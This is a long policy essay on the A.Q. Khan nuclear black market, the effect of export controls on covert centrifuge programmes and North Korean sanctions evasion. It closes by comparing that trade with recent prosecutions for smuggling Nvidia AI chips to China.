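Eleven countries set up a replacement that October, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) lists its members as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. By May 2026 the team had published two reports, one on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and one on its hackers and IT workers. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members think the team lacks the authority of a UN body. The other ten members are all allies or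 close partners of the United States, which makes the team's findings easier for China and Russia to dismiss. Neither report was mainly about buying equipment for centrifuges, so the public now learns less about that trade than it did under the panel.

The second report does show how North Korea can pay for what it wants. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the report found that the country stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, including about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. The American government later put the total for the year above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). North Korea also uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons.

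Libya paid Khan about $100 million over ten years, some of it through banks where investigators could later find records. One cryptocurrency theft brought North Korea about fourteen times as much, which it can move with less help from banks. The published findings do not show that stolen cryptocurrency has paid for centrifuge parts. Still, a country with this much untraced money can afford middlemen, inflated prices and lost shipments.

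North Korea also has a more powerful partner in Russia than any of Khan's customers had. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated that Russian ships had carried between 8 million and 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023. These transfers violate resolutions that Russia voted for. Resolution 1540 relies on governments to police private traders, so it is little use when a permanent member of the Security Council is doing the trading. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had made "very serious" advances in its weapons programme and had "a few dozen" warheads.

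### Could there be another Khan?

Nobody is known to have offered a complete enrichment plant and a bomb design since 2003. According to Salisbury, Iran and North Korea have instead relied heavily on their own purchasing agents, using methods that Khan perfected in the 1970s and 1980s. The reforms may have discouraged private sellers, but there may also have been few customers, because Libya gave up its programme and Iran and North Korea already had the designs they needed.

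Salisbury thinks North Korea could become a seller like Khan. It can enrich uranium, has tested nuclear weapons, and could use its existing purchasing networks abroad to sell, as Khan did. It has also exported nuclear technology before, by helping Syria build a reactor. Salisbury adds that North Korea supplied nuclear material to Libya through Khan's network, but the IAEA could not confirm the material's origin.

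Such sales would probably need approval from North Korea's leaders, who give scientists less freedom to run a private business than Pakistan did. In 2023, Salisbury expected that money problems might tempt the leaders to sell. That looks less likely now, because theft and arms sales to Russia bring in so much money, and selling centrifuges would put that income at risk. But the leaders might have political reasons to help a country such as Iran, which has lost most of its enrichment plants. If they did, there might be no private middleman to arrest, and Russia could veto any new UN sanctions.

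## Did export controls create the hidden trade, delay it or make it harder to see?

Critics blame export controls for the Khan network, while defenders say the controls held it back. They are often arguing about different claims. People tend to confuse four of them, and each depends on a guess about what would have happened if enrichment equipment had been sold openly.

| Claim | What should have happened under open sales, if the claim is right |
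|---|---|
| Controls created the demand for a black market | The same states would have bought openly and had no use for Khan |
| Controls moved purchases to other routes | Buyers would have stayed with their first supplier or method |
| Controls delayed programmes and raised their cost | The same states would have enriched uranium sooner and for less |
| Controls made programmes harder to detect | Outsiders would have learned of the programmes earlier |

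"Open sales" can mean sales subject to inspection or sales with no conditions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member could legally buy a whole enrichment plant if a supplier was willing to sell and the buyer let inspectors in. A state that wanted reactor fuel could accept inspections, but one that wanted a secret bomb would have needed sales with no conditions.

### Would the buyers have bought openly?

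Pakistan best fits the claim that export controls created the hidden trade. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it often bought directly from Dutch firms until their government stopped those sales. Middlemen such as Slebos then became more important. They would have had little to do if sales had been unrestricted. Few governments would have wanted Pakistan's used P-1 centrifuges if Urenco had been free to sell them a new plant.

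Pakistan was hiding the purpose of its purchases before Britain required an export licence for inverters. In 1976 its buyers said the British inverters were for an ordnance factory, even though Britain had no legal means to stop the sale at the time. They may have lied because they expected controls to follow if the truth came out, so export controls may still be partly responsible for the secrecy.

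Iran, Iraq and Libya had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. If they wanted weapons, a sale under inspection was no use to them. Iran's claim that foreign refusals drove it to the black market is at most partly true. The refusals it lists were for reactors, and the 1987 letter proposing to acquire centrifuges already asked for full confidentiality.

North Korea had a different reason for secrecy. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. It evidently then sped up its uranium work as an alternative, according to *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004). Buying centrifuges openly would have revealed that work.

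Export controls created the middlemen's business and their profit margins, and to that extent they created the black market. But most of the customers would have wanted secrecy even without them.

### Where the purchases went

The evidence that controls moved the trade to other countries is better. As the Netherlands and France tightened their controls on rotor parts, Pakistan placed orders in Switzerland, and when the Dutch refused a lathe to a cover firm, the firm bought two from Japan. Without the controls, Pakistan would have had no reason to move these orders.

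It is harder to show that controls on one method pushed Pakistan towards another. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment because the United States had pressed other countries not to help it with reprocessing. But Pakistan started enrichment work in 1974 and gave Khan his laboratory in 1976, two years before France pulled out of the reprocessing plant at Chashma. Losing Chashma therefore can't have started the centrifuge programme, though it probably made the programme more important.

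In his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser, describes a much larger shift from plutonium to uranium. To make plutonium harder to get, supplier countries discouraged reprocessing and promoted the light-water reactor, which is poorly suited to producing weapons material. But light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, which at first only the major nuclear powers could sell. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it worried that it could not meet demand, which gave other countries a respectable reason to want their own enrichment plants.

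A policy against the plutonium route to the bomb added to the demand for centrifuge technology. The centrifuge would have spread to some extent anyway, because by 1970 it was the cheapest way to enrich uranium.

### Iraq's obsolete magnets

Iraq is the best test of whether controls can push a state towards a method that nobody is watching. In the 1980s it tried to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, which sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used this method in the Second World War but abandoned it because it needed enormous amounts of electricity and equipment to produce very little. Much of the engineering was public. Foreign governments did not expect anyone to return to the method, and they learned of Iraq's programme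 only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The method suited a country that expected trouble buying centrifuges, because it needed no rotors and a buyer could explain large magnets and power supplies in many ways. But an export refusal does not seem to have started the programme. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans identifies the catalyst as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraqi scientists responded enthusiastically to Saddam Hussein's order to build a weapon. Any shift in Iraq's effort from reactors to enrichment therefore seems to have resulted from the air raid.

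Iraq also went back to gas centrifuges, the method that governments were trying to control. In 1987 it bought part of H+H Metalform, a German company that made machines for forming metal tubes. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, published by exportcontrols.info, describes the company as an important source of equipment, components and on-site expertise for the centrifuge programme. Foreign intelligence agencies missed this programme too, even though it depended on a supplier in Germany, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The obscurity of electromagnetic separation therefore can't fully explain why Iraq's nuclear work stayed hidden.

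The magnets were well hidden but produced very little. Hymans, a political scientist who studies why weapons programmes fail, writes that Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars on its nuclear weapons effort over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. He quotes a former inspector, Robert Kelley, who called the project "a spectacular failure". If controls did help to push Iraq towards electromagnetic separation, they made the programme somewhat harder for other governments to see, but their larger effect was the money and time Iraq lost.

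Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote a book on the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, disagrees that Iraq was so far from success. She says in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that it came "dangerously close to a major breakthrough". The two views are easier to reconcile if the later centrifuge work was going better than the magnets. Kemp gives this some support by counting Iraq among the few countries whose foreign helpers were good enough to speed up their centrifuge programmes.

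### Kemp's twenty countries

The most radical criticism of export controls is that they no longer matter much for centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or anything on a control list. He bases this on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries.

His argument starts with the American government's publication, between 1958 and 1960, of Gernot Zippe's reports on the Soviet centrifuge design. Washington soon regretted publishing them. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led an effort in 1960 to put new centrifuge research in allied countries under secrecy and export controls, but the commission's staff recognised that secrecy could protect only the latest advances.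 By Kemp's count, nine countries had successful programmes within a decade.

In his chapter for Sokolski's volume, he then looks at how much work it took to develop a basic centrifuge. Seventeen of the twenty countries started with small, simple centrifuges of the Soviet type, and fourteen developed them far enough for weapons use without foreign assistance. They took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a design ready for mass production. The early American and British teams took about 15 months with no more than 15 technical staff and ordinary metalworking equipment. Australia took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme, but never had more than six people working on it.

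Building a plant takes more people but less skill. Kemp calculates that 5,000 simple centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, about enough for one early type of bomb. A workshop with 15 to 30 workers making 20 centrifuges a day would finish them in a year. Based on a German firm's quote from around 1960, about $1,800 per machine in 2012 money, he concludes that the centrifuges might cost less than $10 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from the 2014 article in which Kemp estimates that the whole plant would cost perhaps $20 million and fit in a school cafeteria. Libya paid Khan about five times that amount and never had a working plant.

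Kemp thinks export controls hardly affect such a programme. The lists cover specialised goods, and a simple centrifuge needs few of them. Catch-all controls can apply to ordinary goods, but only if an exporter or official already suspects the buyer, so someone must detect the programme first.

Kemp thinks Khan probably slowed Pakistan down. The drawings he brought from the Netherlands were incomplete, and they described a complicated machine. Pakistan had to make so many compromises to build it that the resulting centrifuge was worse than those most countries developed alone. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges developed independently. Khan then sold the same troublesome design to Iran and Libya.

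Kemp concludes that governments should work mainly on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbours and the prestige of having a bomb. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he still considers export controls useful against better centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges.

### Problems with the twenty countries

Kemp offers strong evidence that small teams with 1960s equipment built working centrifuges in a couple of years, and that better tools have made this easier since. His evidence is weaker as a forecast of what any determined government could do.

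His list includes only countries that ended up with centrifuges. It would miss a country that tried alone, failed and kept quiet, and leaving out such countries makes the average time look shorter. Many of the successes were also in countries like Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, which had plenty of good engineers and well-run laboratories, so we can learn little from them about how Libya would have done on its own.

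"Without foreign assistance" is also a generous description of some of the programmes. Kemp himself writes that the United States deliberately transferred centrifuge technology to Britain in 1960, and the British team is one of his main examples of how little a newcomer needs. (The counts vary a little as well. Nextgov writes of 21 programmes, and a former British ambassador to the IAEA, Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives thirteen unaided successes instead of fourteen.)

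A state with a working centrifuge also has much more to do before it has a bomb. Pakistan is the only country whose first nuclear weapon is known to have used uranium from centrifuges, and it relied on a foreign design and hundreds of foreign purchases. Kemp's central prediction, that a state could go from public reports to a weapon using only simple home-made centrifuges, therefore has no confirmed example. Most of Kemp's fourteen never tried to build a bomb, so their not having built one isn't evidence for or against the prediction.

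### Skill and institutions

Many nuclear weapons programmes have gone badly, which is odd if centrifuges are easy to build. Hymans counts seventeen serious attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and they took about seventeen years. If technology were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster, because more of the science was public and more of the equipment was for sale.

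Hymans blames the slowdown on management. The early projects let scientists and engineers make the technical decisions. Many of the later ones belonged to states under one dominant leader, where politicians could easily interfere and officials who flattered them did better than those who knew the subject. He gives export controls little credit because the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, when he considers inspections and export bans to have been feeble. He doesn't think money explains it either, since the states that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded.

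Hymans's account fits Iraq, where he describes years of distrustful and domineering treatment wearing down the scientists' morale. It fits Libya even better. In War on the Rocks, Braut-Hegghammer writes that weak state capacity hurt both programmes at every stage, and that Libya's was worse off because Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. The account can also explain Pakistan, despite the country's two rival nuclear organisations and minimal oversight. Khan had an unlimited budget and answered to nobody, which is an extreme form of the independence that Hymans thinks engineers need. That independence later made it easy for Khan to sell nuclear technology.

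However, Hymans's comparison cannot separate the effects of bad management from those of restricted supply, because both became more common after 1970. Several of the early projects had considerable open help. India's bomb material came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Kemp lists China's programme among those supported by transfers from other states. Even weak controls may account for some of the extra ten years that later projects took.

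The later buyers also lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives an example from Iran. Its engineers had all the materials they needed, but many of their centrifuges went out of balance and "turned to powder", in the words of the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. It took them some time to trace the fault to something their technicians were doing. An experienced centrifuge builder might have spotted it quickly, but buying drawings and parts doesn't give the buyer that experience.

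Kemp accepts much of this. In his MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he says that a state must know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls therefore still work on governments that lack a team competent enough to build what they can't buy. These governments have to buy nearly everything, and each refusal leaves them with a problem they can't solve themselves.

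### How much time did the controls buy?

The answer depends on whether the alternative to covert buying was an open purchase or a home-made centrifuge. No supplier sold any of the five countries a complete enrichment plant, so the effect of an open purchase is untested. But an experienced firm could surely have built a working plant faster than Pakistan, which took nine years, or Iran, which took twenty. It would also have brought people who knew how to run the plant, which Khan's customers lacked most.

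Libya wanted to buy a finished plant because its own failings left it unable to make one. Without export controls, an open seller could have supplied it, which would have made an enormous difference. The controls help to explain why the only seller Libya could find was a bad one.

The controls look less effective when we consider the alternative of home-made centrifuges. If Kemp is right, Pakistan could have had a simple machine sooner by ignoring both Khan's drawings and the foreign market. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery agrees in his essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He writes that Pakistan had planned a simpler centrifuge and had to change all of its enrichment plans when it adopted Khan's design. On this view, much of the delay came from a bad choice of design rather than from the controls.

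But the two-year figure behind this argument is an average from other countries, most of which had more industry than Pakistan did in 1976. Khan also brought a list of suppliers and the ability to get money out of the government. Pakistan might have built a simple centrifuge in three or four years and then struggled to make thousands of them. The design probably delayed Pakistan somewhat, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

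According to Kemp, Iran's version of the same design, the P-1, was meant to produce about 2.5 units of separation work a year but managed only 0.6 to 1.0, so Iran needed at least two and a half times as many machines to reach the intended output. Export controls had kept the better European designs, and the people who understood them, mostly out of Iran's reach, but had not stopped it from getting Khan's copies of an old design.

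Skilled people seem to have mattered more than hardware. Kemp says only South Africa and Iraq got foreign help good enough to give them a useful centrifuge capability sooner, and in both cases it came from experienced German engineers. Licensing officers are much better at stopping shipments of equipment than at stopping a retired engineer from travelling abroad.

The value of a delay depended on what happened during it. The American government estimated that Pakistan's enrichment slipped by perhaps two years, but the United States spent much of the following decade avoiding a confrontation because of the war in Afghanistan, and Pakistan got its bomb. Iraq had made no highly enriched uranium of its own when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. According to Hymans, it then tried to build a single bomb from a small stock that France and Russia had supplied earlier, but made almost no progress. The war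 that followed the invasion let inspectors in. Libya's programme was easier to give up because the country still had no working plant when Qadhafi decided that he wanted better relations with the West. The controls did not settle the outcome in any of the three countries, but they helped to delay Iraq and Libya until the war and Qadhafi's decision did.

Jenkins makes a similar point about Iran. Controls can make centrifuge work more laborious by forcing a state to develop the technology itself and deal with the faults that follow, but he thinks a state can eventually overcome them. So in 2014, during talks on Iran's programme, he questioned whether it was worth walking away from a deal over the exact number of centrifuges.

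### Could the buyers do without the industrial countries?

Braun and Chyba feared that the controls would become irrelevant in another way, through trade in weapons technology among developing countries. Writing in 2004, just after Khan's confession, they called this trade "second-tier" proliferation to distinguish it from leaks out of the established supplier states. Pakistan was at the centre of one ring of countries that exchanged centrifuge technology, and North Korea was at the centre of another that exchanged missiles. The rings overlapped, so a country could trade one technology for the other.

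Braun and Chyba argue that trade within a proliferation ring would make a weapons programme cheaper and faster, and leave other governments less time to react. If the ring's members could eventually make everything among themselves, they would no longer need anything that the Nuclear Suppliers Group could refuse to supply. As evidence that such trade saves time, Braun and Chyba cite a CIA estimate that North Korea had started developing a centrifuge programme in 2000 and might have a fully working plant by about 2005, whereas Pakistan had taken from 1972 to about 1985.

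That estimate has not held up well. Outsiders first saw a North Korean centrifuge hall in 2010, when Siegfried Hecker visited one. North Korea may have had others running earlier, but on the known record it took ten years or less from the CIA's starting date, or longer if the work began in the 1990s. That is still somewhat faster than Pakistan.

The Khan network was also a poor example of countries becoming independent of industrial suppliers. Most of the countries that made or shipped goods for Libya belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and years later Iran was still getting American pressure gauges through China. North Korea has come closest to the independence Braun and Chyba described, but mostly by building its own factories.

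Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to shorten their development times significantly because they lacked tacit knowledge. He also argued that the network was shaped like a star, with Pakistan at the hub and the customers at the ends, and would fall apart without its hub. This contradicted the common view that it was decentralised and nobody could break it. He wanted the United States to combine benefits with credible threats to make hub states stop selling, and thought this would work better than overthrowing governments.

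Later events mostly support his view of the structure. No comparable seller has become publicly known since Pakistan put Khan under house arrest. David Albright, who has researched the network, said at an event described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) that a network this wide is difficult to organise and therefore rare. But some of the suppliers kept working for a while without the hub. Turkish goods reached Libya after the seizure at Taranto, and nobody could take back the designs on the Tinners' computers.

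A star-shaped network may be fragile but still hard to break if its hub is inside a nuclear-armed state. American officials needed Pakistan's president to stop Khan, and until early 2004 the president had more to lose by acting than by waiting.

Montgomery is less persuasive about North Korea. In his later essay he argues that the spread of centrifuges through Khan was on balance a success for nonproliferation, because the designs slowed the buyers down and exposed them to intelligence agencies. He treats North Korea separately. It chose the better P-2, learned to make the parts at home and now has a growing number of enrichment plants. He correctly notes that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward. But most of the concern about North Korea now is about how many weapons it can make, and Khan's help probably mattered for that.

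### Buying abroad or staying hidden

Buying abroad exposes a nuclear programme to the people who take the order, make the part, ship it and get paid, and an intelligence agency can bribe, bug or impersonate any of them. Libya's programme went undetected for about 16 years, according to a 2005 American commission on intelligence that Kemp cites. The Americans eventually found it because they were already watching Khan. A "disproportionately large volume" of their information concerned its foreign purchases, and they knew little or nothing about what was happening inside the country.

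Programmes that did not depend on purchases from the West were much harder to see. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but American intelligence went on reporting that the Soviets had no centrifuges, and Washington learned otherwise only when the Russians explained it 34 years later. China began centrifuge work in 1961, and American analysts remained unsure about it for almost two decades, even after a human source told them in the 1970s that China had enriched uranium with centrifuges. Buying at home was not the only advantage these countries had, since both were closed and had large nuclear industries, but they were also among the most closely watched in the world.

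North Korea's centrifuge programme was easier to detect when the country was buying from abroad than once it was making parts itself. Montgomery writes that North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions pointed to centrifuges, and he thinks better use of that clue could have constrained the programme.

Kemp therefore warns that shutting down the black market could backfire. Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya all did some centrifuge work on their own before they turned to foreign helpers, and he thinks their later dependence on those helpers exposed them. A future government with no network like Khan's to turn to might keep relying on its own engineers and remain undetected.

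Buying abroad did not always expose a programme. Iraq bought from German suppliers on a large scale, yet foreign intelligence agencies missed both of its enrichment programmes. Purchases leave evidence, but someone has to look for it. Few people did, partly because most Western experts thought until the mid-1990s that centrifuges were too complex for countries like Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to a Wilson Center summary of a talk by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis. Production at home doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because people talk. An Iranian opposition group, for example, revealed the site at Natanz.

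Export controls made programmes harder to see than open sales would have. The IAEA would have known about a plant sold under inspection from the first day. But the sale would also have been more dangerous, because it would have given the owner a working plant, and Kemp notes that a government that seized control of one might make enough highly enriched uranium for weapons within days.

Governments that already restrict sales have to choose how tightly to do it, and how much information they lose by tightening controls depends on the buyer. Libya could not have switched to a secret programme that made its own centrifuges, because it had tried for a decade without building one that worked. Intelligence agencies would therefore have lost very little information if controls on Libya had been tighter. A state with competent engineers can make more of its own parts when it can't buy them, so tighter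 controls delay it less and may lose more information. It is hard to tell in advance which sort of state a buyer is. Western experts underestimated Pakistan in the 1970s, and after 1991 many of them overestimated Iraq.

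## How are restricted AI chips acquired covertly, and does it resemble the Khan network?

The trade in AI chips, the processors for training and running large AI models, also involves middlemen and false destinations. The United States restricts their export to China, and American prosecutors have charged a growing number of people with smuggling them there. The chips in these cases come from Nvidia, an American company.

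### What the United States restricts

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the first controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended these controls. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to China and, since November 2023, to supply them to a company headquartered there, even for use elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters rule still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

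US policy on much of the rest has changed. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications for certain chips. Those sales still need a licence, and Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

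The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because of the risk of diversion, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not for most sales to American companies there. It also limits how much computing power data centres can rent to Chinese companies.

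### How many chips have reached China?

The most careful public estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of China's AI training capacity that year, but the full range is 1 to 40 percent.

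CNAS produced these figures by repeatedly simulating two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud computing company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and divert some of the chips. Some of the model's inputs are quantities nobody has counted, such as how many of these front companies exist. CNAS based its inputs on known cases where it could, but those may not be typical of undetected ones.

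CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia model slightly older than the H200. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could easily have exaggerated or advertised the same chips twice.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a newer and much higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and about 2 for each Blackwell chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 750,000 to just over a million chips. The SemiAnalysis figure appears to be a total for all years, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the CNAS estimate for 2024.

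Nvidia disputes that smuggling on this scale makes sense. A spokesperson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter", partly because the company does not support or repair them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so. The same article cites a Reuters report that quotes an unnamed American official as saying the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.

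### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025 American officials announced that they had broken up a smuggling ring in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. KEDT (2025) reported that the U.S. attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources".

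The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. He first ordered 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, so the sale looked domestic, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

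The second order was for 300 baseboards, worth $55.6 million. The buyer this time was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, but Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents detained the goods in Atlanta in February 2025, when he tried to export them.

The ring then used warehouses around New York. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company there, had workers cover Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand name "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers described the chips as "adapters", and five shipments passed through the warehouses on their way to Canada and probably China.

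In May 2025 somebody told the authorities about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and then secretly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and a person connected with Fortune Global offered the agent a $1 million ransom. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese data centre company, organised a team to inspect the chips before the ransom was paid. After the money arrived, the smugglers came with three lorries to collect the chips, and BIS detained the chips again.

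The $160 million includes attempted exports, and officials seized more than $50 million worth of chips, so perhaps $110 million worth at most got through. Some of the chips were H200s. On the day officials announced the case, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, but Hsu's exports were still unlawful because he had no licence.

### The server case in New York

A much larger case became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* concerns whole servers containing Nvidia chips. Super Micro Computer made the servers, though the indictment doesn't name the company. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

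According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth were allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

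The defendants allegedly created false records showing the Southeast Asian company as the end user. They filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers to fool Super Micro's own auditors in August 2025 and, later, Commerce Department inspectors. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

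The Justice Department's announcement leaves unclear what first made investigators suspicious. The fake servers must have helped them once they had the film, because a buyer with real servers doesn't need replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, as well as obstructing justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice now says, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), that some of the diversion was done for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company,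 and its customers.

| Defendant | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Gatekeeper | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; court set sentencing for February 2026 |
| Fanyue Gong | Gatekeeper | Pleaded not guilty |
| Benlin Yuan | Gatekeeper | Pleaded not guilty |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Super Micro servers | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro servers | Pleaded not guilty; trial reportedly due in March 2027 |
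| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Super Micro servers | Charged; a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case |
| Shuwei Shao | Super Micro servers | Charged in December 2026 |

*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives the trial date, but it is a weaker source than the court announcements. Sun's plea makes it likely that the scheme existed roughly as prosecutors describe it, but does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew.

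If the New York charges are right, CNAS's minimum estimate looks too low. One smuggler in the CNAS report sold servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $510 million worth of servers would hold about 10,000 chips. A single scheme would have moved about as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as CNAS's minimum estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

### Where the methods match

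Hao Global did much the same job as OPAK Intertrade, the Swiss letterbox company that Henk Slebos used to buy equipment for Pakistan. Both acted as an ordinary-looking Western customer between the manufacturer and the real buyer. Pakistan also bought its first British inverters through a firm in Germany, another supplier country. Buying was even easier for Hsu, because a sale within the United States needed no export licence and Lenovo had less reason to ask where the chips would end up.

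The chips also travel through third countries, as the Khan network's goods did through Dubai, its main hub. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Canada appear in the chip cases, on the shipping route or in the payments. In another case from March 2026, three men allegedly tried to send chips to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The November 2026 rule covers some of these countries. But in July BIS (2026) had eased exports to the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, by moving it from two groups of restricted countries to a more favoured one. Traders looking for a new route will notice the difference, though it is not evidence that chips are being diverted there.

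Hsu changed routes after the Atlanta seizure, a small example of displacement. Pakistan had done the same with rotor parts when the Dutch and French tightened their controls. In both cases the authorities stopped one shipment but left the buyer free to try again.

The false end users in chip smuggling closely resemble those the Khan network used. Hsu's AI company in Thailand served the same purpose as the Punjab Fertilizer Company, which tried to buy a Japanese lathe for Pakistan, or the Jordanian water plants named in the fake contract for Libya's piping. The false cargo descriptions are similar too. CNAS reports that smugglers have labelled chip shipments as tea or toys, and the BBC China's manifest listed its centrifuge parts as used machine parts.

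The Khan network had no equivalent of the replica servers, because its suppliers rarely had to show anyone where the goods had gone. A false certificate was usually enough. American officials and companies now sometimes check after delivery, so the alleged smugglers had to put much more work into the deception, which may still have worked for months.

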